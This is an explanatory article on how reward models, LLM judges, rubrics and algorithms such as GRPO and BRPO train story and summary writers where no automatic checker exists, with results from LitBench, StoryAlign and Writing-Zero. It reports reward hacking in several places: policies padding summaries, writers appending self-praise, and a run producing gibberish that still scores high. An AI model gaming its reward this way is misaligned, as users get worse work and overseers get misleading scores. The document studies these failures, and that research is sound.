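# Training signals for prose and art when no automatic check exists

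## How a learned score replaces a checker for prose and art

Developers first train text and image generators on a large body of human work, then train them further against a score. The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number, and training makes outputs with high numbers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the number can come from a verifier, a program that decides by rule whether an output is correct. Nobody has written a verifier for short stories or paintings, so developers use substitutes that are all based in some way on human judgement. The result depends on how well the substitute reflects what readers and viewers want.

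If a prompt asks for 17 times 24, the verifier checks the answer for 408. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual rule, which gives a reward of 1 if the response is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models for creative writing, states the same rule but with −1 for a wrong answer.

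In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a typical user request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and then returns home. A program could confirm that the story mentions a bear, a seal and a beach, but confirming that the bear gets home is harder, and the program could not judge whether the friendship is convincing or the ending disappointing. There is also no reference story to check against, because many different stories could satisfy the request. Jia and colleagues describe a spectrum of tasks, with maths and code at one end, creative writing and long conversations at the other, and loosely structured question answering in between.

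One rule people tried for prose is ROUGE, long a standard measure for summaries, which counts the overlap in wording between a machine's summary and one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with the choices of paid labellers. On pairs of summaries from an ordinary fine-tuned model, ROUGE picked the labellers' favourite about 57% of the time. On pairs from the paper's own model, trained on human feedback, it did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance. ROUGE stopped matching the labellers' choices as the summaries improved, even though summaries are far more constrained than stories.

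### What stands in for the checker

The most common substitute for a checker is a reward model, which is trained on preference data to score outputs. The data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt and labelled to show which one a person preferred. The scores therefore reflect the taste of the people who did the labelling. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in some broader sense. Their labellers were also not the users who had typed the prompts, so a labeller comparing two stories about a bear had to guess whether the request came from a parent at bedtime or from someone testing the software.

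An LLM judge is a large language model that developers prompt or train to score outputs or choose between them. Human judgement enters less directly here, through the instructions somebody wrote for the judge and the human text and feedback that shaped it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had their judges give each output a whole number from 0 to 9, using a prompt with rules about following instructions precisely and being helpful, accurate and harmless. They trained these judges on scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, so no person graded the outputs at that stage. A generative reward model, which writes a critique before giving its score or choice, falls between the two designs.

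Developers can also write down what they are looking for in a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, that a judge applies to an output. A rubric depends on the judgement of whoever picked the criteria and of the judge that decides whether a text meets them. Stiennon and colleagues gave their human labellers something close to a rubric for summaries. It listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with items near the top generally counting for more. They also told labellers that there were no hard rules for trading one item against another, and that this skill would come with practice and feedback. Part of the standard therefore stayed unwritten, even for a summary of under 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

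A panel uses a rule to combine the verdicts of several judges, human or machine. The simplest case is a majority vote among three labellers.

None of these has displaced the others. Jia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mainstream practice for tasks without a checkable answer still relied largely on reward models that output a single number. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues described human or AI feedback as the predominant approach for such tasks. The single-number reward model is the oldest and simplest design.

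### From pairs to a score

People find it easier to say which of two stories they like better than to give a story 7.3 out of 10. A reward model has to turn the first sort of judgement into the second, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics that links scores to choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

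If bear stories A and B score 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the model predicts that a labeller will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Fitting uses this formula in reverse, working from the labellers' choices to the scores. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They feed in the prompt with story A, then the prompt with story B, and get two scores. Training reduces the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the labeller chose A and 1.17 if the labeller chose B, and the correction to the scores is also larger for B. Over tens of thousands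 of pairs, training adjusts the weights until the observed choices are as probable as the model can make them. Statisticians call this a maximum-likelihood fit.

Ouyang and colleagues got more comparison pairs from each labeller by asking for rankings. A labeller ranked between four and nine responses to one prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data, meaning it fit the training examples at the expense of new ones. Pairs from one ranking share responses, so the model saw each response repeatedly. Processing all pairs from a prompt together prevented the overfitting and took less computation.

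The formula rests on assumptions that matter for fiction. Only the difference between scores counts, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 predict the same choices as 1.2 and 0.4. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to every score under a prompt changes no predicted preference. Comparisons between outputs for the same prompt therefore cannot establish whether a sonnet that scores 2 on one prompt is better than a thriller that scores 1 on another. The formula also ranks all outputs for a prompt on a single scale. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, A must beat C 83% of the time, and the formula cannot represent readers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A prediction of 69% also does not distinguish a readership that mildly favours A from one in which about a third will always want B.

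In the formula, A and B can be texts or other samples, such as two pictures for the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues expected the method to work for any task in which people can compare samples, including speech synthesis and music.

### Training against the score

Once the reward model exists, it takes the verifier's place. The policy writes, the reward model scores, and training raises the score. Left at that, the policy would move towards whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything that labellers ever saw. The standard objective therefore contains a brake:

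maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π(y|x) the probability that the policy produces y, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the model it started from. The average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from that model, so the second term is called the KL penalty. β sets its weight. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. At that setting, a summary that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.115 points. They included the term to discourage the policy from collapsing into one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

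The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which Rafailov and colleagues derive:

π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Training multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A story that the starting model would almost never write stays rare unless its score is very high, so training mostly shifts probability among outputs the model could already produce.

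β decides how harshly it chooses. Go back to the two bear stories, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, and assume that the starting model was equally likely to write either. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes A 2.2 times as often as B, which is the very ratio (0.69 to 0.31) in which labellers would choose them. With β at 0.05 the exponent is 0.8 divided by 0.05, or 16, and A becomes nearly nine million times as likely. A mild preference among labellers has turned into a near-certainty in the policy. A run of finite length need not get to this optimum, but that is the direction in which training pulls, and it pulls just as hard if the gap of 0.8 was an error of the reward model.

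Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the formula to express the score r in terms of the policy, as β times the log of the probability ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores for the same prompt. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), is simpler to run, but it relies on the same human judgement and the same assumption that a single scale can represent it.

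### Four drafts in a group

Those who do keep a separate score need a way to use it to adjust the model. The 2020 and 2022 systems used an algorithm called PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which needs another network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works without that network. GRPO samples several outputs from the policy for the same prompt and uses their average score as the expected score.

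If the policy writes four drafts of the bear story and the judge scores them 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. (Software that divides by three instead of four when averaging the squared deviations gets ±1.22.) Training then makes the words of the last draft more likely and those of the first less likely, and has little effect on the middle two. It also clips each step to limit how far one batch can move the policy.

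The basic version of GRPO gives every token in a draft the same advantage. If the fourth draft scored 8 because of one good line of dialogue, training reinforces its clumsy opening paragraph just as much. With enough drafts this averages out, since clumsy openings also appear in drafts that score badly.

Because of the division, scores of 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 produce exactly the same advantages as 6, 7, 7 and 8. A difference that may be only noise in the judge then affects the policy as strongly as one any reader would notice. This hardly matters with a verifier, because a gap between 0 and 1 always separates a wrong answer from a right one. Four drafts that all score 7 give no signal. Liu and colleagues got finer scores from their 0-to-9 judges by averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 thus yields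 7.4. This breaks ties, but it also produces more of the small differences that the division magnifies.

*DeepSeekMath* points out that GRPO fits learned scores well in one respect, because reward models learn from comparisons between outputs for the same question and GRPO uses their scores only for such comparisons. Subtracting the group mean removes any arbitrary amount the reward model adds to every score for a prompt, so the scores for a sonnet and a thriller don't need to be comparable. Group sizes vary a good deal; DeepSeek sampled 64 outputs per question, while Liu and colleagues sampled 8.

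Papers that use GRPO differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* kept it, with a weight of 0.04. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model on maths with a rule-based verifier, leaves it out. That seems safe, because the verifier's right answer stays right however far the policy has moved from its starting point. Liu and colleagues also left it out, even though they used learned judges instead of a verifier, because it didn't improve performance in their tests. Without the penalty, the formula for the optimum no longer applies, and the objective favours the highest-scoring output. Developers then have to rely on limiting the length of the run, or on updating the judge, to keep the policy producing outputs that the judge can score reliably. *DeepSeekMath* explored updating the judge by retraining its reward model on new outputs from the policy mixed with 10% of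 older data.

Developers can also use a score without training the writer. Best-of-n means generating n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. With the four drafts above, n is 4 and the reader gets the draft that scored 8. A larger n makes the result depend more on the score, including its mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to compare scoring methods. As selection grew stronger, summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level of human approval, than those chosen by their reward models. Developers can then train a model on the winners. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a similar approach, using summaries that a model had refined in response to human comments. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, give or take five points.

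### The 2020 and 2022 systems, and how far their labellers agreed

Most of this method took its familiar form in two OpenAI projects. In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts and the short summaries that posters had added to them. Labellers compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model was trained on these comparisons (the released set has 64,832). PPO then trained a policy against the reward model, with a KL penalty. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about five points, but people still preferred the summaries from a larger version, with 6.7 billion parameters, around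 65% of the time.

InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended the use of a reward model from one narrow task to whatever users asked for. About 40 contractors did the labelling. Text generation, such as writing a story about a bear, was by far the largest category in the reward model's dataset, at 45.6% of requests. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

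Researchers outside OpenAI later reproduced its summarisation work in the open and again found that quality rose with model size (*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, 2024). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest edition September 2026) describes preference training as one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It associates preference training largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

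Both OpenAI teams measured how often people agreed on which output was better. Random choices would agree half the time.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labeller with labeller, training data | 72% |
| | Researcher with researcher | 73% ± 4 |
| | Labeller with researcher, on the same subset | 77% ± 2 |
| | Majority of three labellers with researchers | 77%, up from 72% for single labels |
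| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| | Labellers who supplied none | 77.3% ± 1.3 |

These figures come from careful labelling. The 2020 team trained its labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. Labelling had gone wrong in an earlier project, where labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Even with this care, people disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. On the hardest ones, between two similar summaries from the same policy, they agreed around 65% of the time. The table shows that three labels per pair were better than one, but the team usually bought only one so it could cover more pairs.

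This disagreement limits how well a learned score can predict labellers' choices. Even a perfect reward model, which always picks the output most labellers would choose, would match individual labels only between 73% and about 84% of the time. It would reach 84% if all comparisons were equally hard, because an agreement rate of 73% would then mean that each label matches the majority view about 84% of the time. It would reach only 73% if some comparisons were obvious and the rest split labellers evenly. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% on labellers whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% on labellers they had not, so they had little left to learn if the ceiling is near 73%, but much more if it is near 84%.

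For prose, the kind of disagreement matters more than the rate. When Stiennon and colleagues (2020) discussed comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that many disputes about summaries arise because one person overlooked something. Two readers who differ over a sad ending may not have overlooked anything. Stiennon and colleagues thought a good summary was fairly easy to define, but wrote that where people might disagree about what is right, researchers' own labels are probably not a suitable standard, and the people the technology affects should help set the standard.

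A reward model can also fail to reflect preferences that people share. The 2020 team had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then looked at the edits that also made the summaries shorter. Other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model had learned to favour length more than its labellers did.

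Because of that gap, researchers call the score that training optimises a proxy score, to distinguish it from the quality it is meant to represent. Lambert calls the reward signal in this kind of training "at best a proxy objective". Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits flaws in its reward to score well without doing the task well, for example by padding a summary because the reward model overrates length. Drift occurs when the proxy score increasingly diverges during training from the judgements of the people it is meant to represent. An early version of Stiennon and colleagues' reward model ended up ranking summaries contrary to their labellers' preferences. They could see this only because they went back to the labellers with samples from policies optimised to different degrees.

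## A reward model trained on Reddit votes for stories

Paid labellers are slow and expensive, but some websites already collect readers' votes on stories. On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with more than a million stories, one user posts a prompt, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) turned these votes into preference pairs and trained reward models on them. One prompt was for a story with a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the story with more votes, a singer bows to thunderous applause but turns out to be in the shower. In the other, Satan beats God, and the last line reveals that the fight took place in an asylum.

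### From upvotes to pairs

*StoryER* (2022), a forerunner of *LitBench*, drew 100,000 pairs of stories from the same forum, each matching a story with at least 50 upvotes to one with zero or fewer under the same prompt. A story may have no votes because it is bad or because hardly anyone opened it. Some low-scoring posts are not stories. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which builds another dataset from the forum, had to discard 1,957 moderators' removal notices, all with low scores. Its high-scoring stories were also 1.3 times as long as the others. A reward model trained on raw votes could therefore predict them quite well by detecting removal notices and favoring longer stories.

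Fein and colleagues kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes, and dropped those under 50 words or over 2,048 tokens. They paired two stories only if the vote totals differed by at least 25%. Because a story posted early has longer to collect votes, they required the winner (the story with more votes) to be the later of the two. The winner was the longer story in 65.25% of pairs, so they sorted the pairs into 100 buckets by difference in length and removed pairs until winners were shorter as often as they were longer. This left 43,827 training pairs, from 50,309 stories posted before 2023, and 2,480 test pairs, from 3,543 stories posted since.

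To check the filters, the researchers trained a small, one-billion-parameter model on less strictly filtered versions of the data. With 395,000 pairs and no rule about posting time, it reached 65% on the test set. With 1.03 million pairs and the timing rule, but without balancing length, it reached 70% and usually chose the longer story. Both scores were lower than the same model achieved when trained on the much smaller filtered set. The comparison slightly favors the filters, since the same rules produced the test pairs.

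### Judges with and without training

Fein and colleagues first tried ten existing models as judges, since an LLM judge doesn't need to be trained on votes. They showed each judge both stories, asked for an explanation and then a choice, and averaged the results over the two orders, because judges tend to favour the story in a particular position. They also wrote six prompts, three of which explicitly asked the judge to predict the Reddit vote, and kept the one that worked best for each family of models.

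Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the votes most often, at 73.1%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71.0% and GPT-4.1 70.2%, while two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, reached 59.9% and 58.1%. All these judges date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how a current model would score.

Training on the votes helped small models a lot. A Bradley–Terry reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 78%, and a Qwen model trained to output only the letter A or B scored slightly lower. The five-point lead over Claude is probably real, though the test pairs are not independent. Many share a story, and the released test file contains repeated comparisons, which *EnGRICH* (2026) keeps when it reuses the file.

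Accuracy unexpectedly fell to 72% when Fein and colleagues trained a generative reward model to reason before giving the letter. Larger models lost less accuracy, with the best reaching 74%, but none matched the versions that answered immediately. Fein and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning, though useful in maths and code, adds noise when judging whether a story works. They also found that verdicts were right 14.8% more often when the judge's explanation discussed plot, but most other features of the text had little to do with accuracy.

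A narrower explanation is that the reward model learned its reasoning from explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70.2% of the time when it acted as a judge. A model that imitates such explanations may also miss what GPT-4.1 missed. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against imitating another model's reasoning than against reasoning in general. Reasoning that a model developed by being rewarded for correct verdicts might do better.

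### What 78% means when the label is a vote

The highest accuracy that any model could reach is unknown, because Fein and colleagues could not rerun the vote, whereas the OpenAI teams could measure how often their labellers agreed. The filters admit a pair with 14 votes against 10, and many of the losing stories are close to the minimum of 10. If two equally appealing stories could each expect 12 votes, with votes arriving independently, their totals would differ by four or more nearly half the time. Chance therefore decided some of the 22% of pairs that the reward model gets "wrong".

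A reward model can also score well by repeating the votes' mistakes, which is harder to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the vote picks the story a careful reader would prefer in 85% of pairs. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the vote's mistakes, 78% agreement with the votes implies 90% agreement with the careful reader. If the model repeats every mistake the vote makes, it agrees with the careful reader in only 63% of pairs. The test set can't distinguish these cases because its only labels are the votes.

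Votes can be misleading because they also depend on social dynamics, humour, the time of posting and the author's existing reputation, according to Fein and colleagues. The timing rule addresses the advantage of posting early, but not the advantage of being well known. In the July 2025 version of the paper, they add that people upvote partly for personal and social reasons such as altruism, and that Reddit's users have been reported to skew male, educated and middle-aged. The prompt also affects a story's score. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, among prompts with several stories, knowing the prompt removes 48% of the uncertainty about whether a story scored 10 or more. Much of that reduction would appear even with random labels, because there are fewer than three stories per prompt on average. Comparing stories only within a prompt, as *LitBench* does, avoids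 the problem of differences between prompts altogether.

Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs to see what the forum rewards. Winners often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or wordplay. Losers tended to be dry or confusing, and they seldom lost because of bad grammar. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks texts down into a small number of recognisable traits, and predicted the votes from those traits alone with 61.2% accuracy. Characters' inner thoughts and self-reference counted in a story's favour. The largest weight they list was negative, for sustained first-person narration. Long explanations of an invented world also counted against a story. Most readers would consider some of these preferences signs of quality, but the dislike of first-person narration looks much more like the taste of one forum.

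### Asking people about new stories

The human study gives some idea of how far that taste travels. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 *LitBench* prompts, and the Llama reward model ranked them. Fein and colleagues then showed the top and bottom stories for each prompt to 46 crowd workers in the US and UK, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The workers chose the reward model's favourite 56.4% of the time and its least favourite 43.6%. (The 2025 version gives 57% and 41%, and puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's picks at chance.)

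This is a weak result for such an easy comparison. The model only had to separate its best story from its worst out of 64, yet in the Bradley–Terry formula a 56.4% preference corresponds to a score difference of just 0.26. One pair per prompt would give 400 to 520 judgements of only 40 pairs. The margin of error would be about five percentage points either way if the judgements were independent, and larger because many of them share a pair. Disagreement among readers may have lowered the figure, and so may similarities between stories that one language model writes for the same prompt. Still, the preference is much closer to chance than the 78% figure would suggest.

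Fein and colleagues report similar evidence in an appendix to the 2026 paper. They ran their best reward model on five other tests of writing quality, which mostly compare edited drafts of machine-written text. It scored 66.8% on one, 53.8% on another and between 47% and 50% on the remaining three. Training on whole stories by people was therefore very little help in judging which edits improve a machine's draft.

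### StoryAlign and the pull of machine prose

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with machine-written stories directly in *StoryAlign*. Their test set has 1,133 items, each with one chosen story and three rejected ones, so guessing scores 25%. In 624 items, language models wrote all four stories. Four other language models ranked them, and people checked the ranking, or made their own where the models disagreed strongly. The other 509 items compare a human story from r/WritingPrompts with three machine-written ones. The human story was presumed best, and annotators only had to confirm it.

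GPT-4o did best among existing models, with 66.3%. Several standard reward models fell below chance. One scored 14.9%, close to the roughly 14% expected from a model that always preferred machine prose to human prose and otherwise guessed. Consistent with this, Xia and colleagues found that existing models performed much worse on the items with a human story. By the same arithmetic, a model whose only skill was recognising human writing would score about 59%.

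The paper's own reward model, StoryReward, reached 75.0% when built on Qwen and 61.4% when built on Llama, using the same training data. Only the Qwen version clearly beats the 59% that a model could score just by recognising human prose. Its 75% is also harder to reach than 75% on pairs, because the chosen story has to beat three rivals. If those were three independent comparisons, the model would need to get each one right about 91% of the time.

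The final training data had 93,729 pairs, but only about 6,000 used readers' behaviour as the label. Those came from Douban, a Chinese website, and the story with more readers counted as better. In about 30,000 others, a language model rewrote part of a human story, such as the ending, and the original counted as better. In another 10,000, two language models continued a story, and the continuation by the model that had seen the human author's text counted as better. Xia and colleagues checked the assumptions behind these last two methods on 20 examples each. Language models supplied both the stories and the labels for most of the remaining pairs.

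They first trained on human stories against machine stories directly, and switched to this mixture because accuracy was below 30%. The model could probably tell the two apart by surface features without having to learn anything about stories. Replacing the rewritten pairs in the final mixture with ordinary machine pairs lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Replacing the Douban pairs lowered it by only 1.1, so popularity contributed rather little to this reward model.

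### Matching grammar, facts and length

A reward model might also score well just because one of the two texts is defective. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to avoid this. Twenty language models wrote responses in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals, and an automatic screen removed about 15% for errors or for ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by a point or more. The benchmark contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

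Scalar (single-number) reward models averaged 52.7%, and prompted LLM judges 53.9%. The paper's headline figure of 81.8% for generative reward models comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, and only in English; it scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%, and the best scalar model was in the same range, with 62.6% in English. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) later reported 44.7% on the same benchmark for RRM-7B, another reward model that reasons before judging. *LitBench* tests the effect of written reasoning better, because it compared versions trained on the same votes, whereas these models also differ in many other ways.

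The scalar average needs some care too. One of the four scalar models was built for mathematics, and none was trained on story preferences as the *LitBench* models were. Two have identical English scores in all eight genres, which suggests a copying error. The texts were also not fully matched for length. Chosen English texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, though the medians, 962 and 792, are closer. Ying and colleagues emphasize swings between genres, such as one scalar model's scores of 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on role-play. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so they probably rest on 11 pairs, and a single verdict would change a score by about nine points.

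| Test set | What counts as right | Chance | Best prompted judge | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LitBench* | The story with more upvotes | 50% | 73.1% | 78% |
| *StoryAlign* | The human story, or the top-ranked machine story | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | The text annotators scored higher | 50% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

### Stories that nobody wrote for the score

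The texts in all three test sets existed before the reward models scored them, and no person or machine wrote them to score well. On a fixed set, a flaw in the reward model lowers accuracy only as often as it comes up. If the model overrates a trick that appears in one story in 200, fixing that flaw could not raise the 78% accuracy by more than about a point.

Training a writer on the score makes the trick more common. At a KL weight of 0.05, as in the bear-story example, an undeserved bonus of 0.3 makes an output about 400 times as likely at the optimum. Other things being equal, the trick would go from appearing in one story in 200 to appearing in two out of three. This is one reason agreement on a fixed set can fail to predict how training turns out.

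StoryReward has a bias that a model trained on its scores could exploit. The stories it picks vary more in sentence length than the correct answers do, by 11.8% on the statistic that Xia and colleagues use. They suspect that StoryReward treats this variation, which is typical of human prose, as a sign of quality. The bias did little harm in their own trial. They had a larger Llama model write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and in head-to-head comparisons people ranked StoryReward's pick below the rival reward model's less than 30% of the time. But the Llama model had never received StoryReward's scores, so it could not have learned to vary its sentence lengths to raise them.

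## Training a story writer against a judge that compares drafts

Jia and colleagues wrote *Writing-Zero* partly because they saw that models trained against scalar reward models wrote increasingly long texts and added passages explaining or praising their own writing. One test request was for a message to a friend after a breakup, using food as a metaphor and never mentioning the breakup. The scalar-trained model put the message under a heading that advertised its emotional intelligence and added an analysis of its own metaphors, both of which a user would have to delete before sending the message.

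On an internal test, such explanations made up 22% of the average output of one scalar-trained model, but under 5% for a model trained with the method that Jia and colleagues propose. The scalar-trained model's outputs were also 45% longer. In the new method, the judge reads two drafts side by side and writes a critique before choosing between them, and the training algorithm uses those choices instead of separate scores.

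### A judge that writes its own criteria

The judge is a generative reward model prompted to follow a fixed series of steps. It first classifies the request, for example as creative writing or a factual question. It then writes criteria for that request, each with a scale from 1 to 10, to supplement four general ones: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. For the story about the bear and the seal, it might add a criterion on whether the friendship is convincing. Next it compares the drafts on every criterion and assigns the criteria weights that add up to 100%. Finally, it scores both drafts and picks the one with the higher weighted average.

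Jia and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model to compare drafts, then used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched the labels in a set of preference pairs. The judge's training therefore had labels to check its output against, which the writer's never has. They call their rewards for writing "verifiable" in this sense, though the labels are still somebody's preferences. After fine-tuning, the judge tended to favour whichever draft came second, but reinforcement learning largely removed this bias. They had to stop the reinforcement learning run early because a filter was discarding more than 95% of the training examples and progress had become too slow.

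### One draft as the yardstick

GRPO needs a reward for every draft in a group, but this judge can only compare two at a time. Comparing every pair in a group of eight would take 28 verdicts. Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), the algorithm in *Writing-Zero*, needs seven because it picks one draft at random as the reference and has the judge compare each of the others with it. A draft gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it loses. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reuses the scheme and gives the reference 0.

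Suppose the writer produces eight drafts of the bear story, and the judge would consistently rank them from A, the best, to H, the worst.

| Reference | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| F | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Average over all eight possible references | +0.875 | +0.625 | +0.375 | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.375 | −0.625 | −0.875 |

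With D as the reference, three drafts gain and four lose. Draft E loses to D but beats F, so a single reward is weak evidence of a middling draft's quality. The effect of the random choice of reference averages out over many groups, and the last row matches the judge's full ranking.

BRPO has a second filter, which drops a prompt if the absolute value of the group's total reward is more than 0.6 times the group size. With B as the reference, one draft wins and six lose, for a total of −5. That is 0.625 times the group size of eight in absolute terms, so BRPO drops the prompt. Jia and colleagues want to avoid unusually good or bad references, because nearly every draft then gets the same reward and the writer may pick up superficial features of the reference. In this example, only C, D, E and F survive as references. A and B beat all four, so they always receive the same reward, and training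 no longer favours the best draft over the second best.

Jia and colleagues considered using a strong draft from an earlier round as the reference. They decided against it because the writer improves, and an old draft soon becomes too easy to beat.

Using only wins and losses also limits how much a draft can gain from a flaw in the judge in one step. If a scalar model gives seven drafts a 7 and wrongly gives the eighth a 30, GRPO's usual calculation gives the eighth draft an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Under BRPO, the eighth draft gets +1, like any other winner. But a trick that wins every comparison gets +1 every time, so training can still make it more common.

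### A less accurate judge and a better writer

On two sets of Chinese writing pairs, the pairwise judge picked the preferred text 57.5% and 54.8% of the time. Jia and colleagues' own scalar model, which had far more data than the judge (200,000 preference examples), was right 64.7% and 62.8% of the time. Based on accuracy on fixed pairs, the scalar model should have trained the better writer.

When training started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, the scalar run's outputs soon turned into largely unreadable gibberish. The scalar-trained writer still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark marked by a language model. This was the highest score in the comparison. Writing-Zero, trained with the pairwise judge from the same starting point, scored 8.29. Jia and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on human annotations of responses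 to their own 211 test requests, and did not use it to train the writer. Under this reward model, the scalar-trained writer scored 2.83 and Writing-Zero scored 3.84.

This reference judge is also a scalar reward model, so a model that outputs a single number can still give gibberish a low score. It had two advantages over the scalar model used in training. It had been trained on responses to the same requests it was scoring, and no writer had been trained against it in a way that could exploit its weaknesses.

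The human evaluation covered a different writer, Writing-R1, which started from a model that could already follow instructions. On 166 requests, people preferred Writing-R1 to its starting model 47 times and the starting model 13 times, with 106 ties. Against a version trained with the scalar reward model, Writing-R1 won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties. If those two writers were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The evidence for the pairwise judge is therefore much stronger when training starts from a raw model, where the scalar run collapsed, than when it starts from a competent writer.

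The sample outputs fit this. Asked for a farewell card to a cat of 15 years, the scalar-trained version wrote four alternatives and explained their design. Writing-R1 wrote one poem, followed by a five-point explanation. The judge's format, its training data and the algorithm all changed together, so it is also hard to tell which change helped.

### Better labels, a constraint check and a human story

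Li and colleagues at Alibaba kept the random reference and concentrated on the judge. Professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs of stories. Li and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair and choose a story twice, once in each order, and kept the roughly 1,400 pairs where both choices matched the screenwriter's. They trained their judge to imitate these analyses, then trained it further on the remaining pairs and on others where several commercial models agreed, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

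On 500 more pairs labelled by screenwriters, the largest version of the judge was 63.1% accurate after imitation and 68.3% after practice. Smaller versions gained about as much. Rewarding correct verdicts thus seems to make written reasoning more useful than imitation alone does. Imitation alone had lowered accuracy in *LitBench*.

A scalar model of the same size reached only 54.1% on these pairs, whereas in *Writing-Zero* the scalar model did better than the one that writes critiques. The amount of human data probably explains much of this reversal. A language model that writes a critique can draw on what it already knows about stories, but a scalar model has to learn more of its standard from the labels, and a few thousand labels from screenwriters give it little to learn from.

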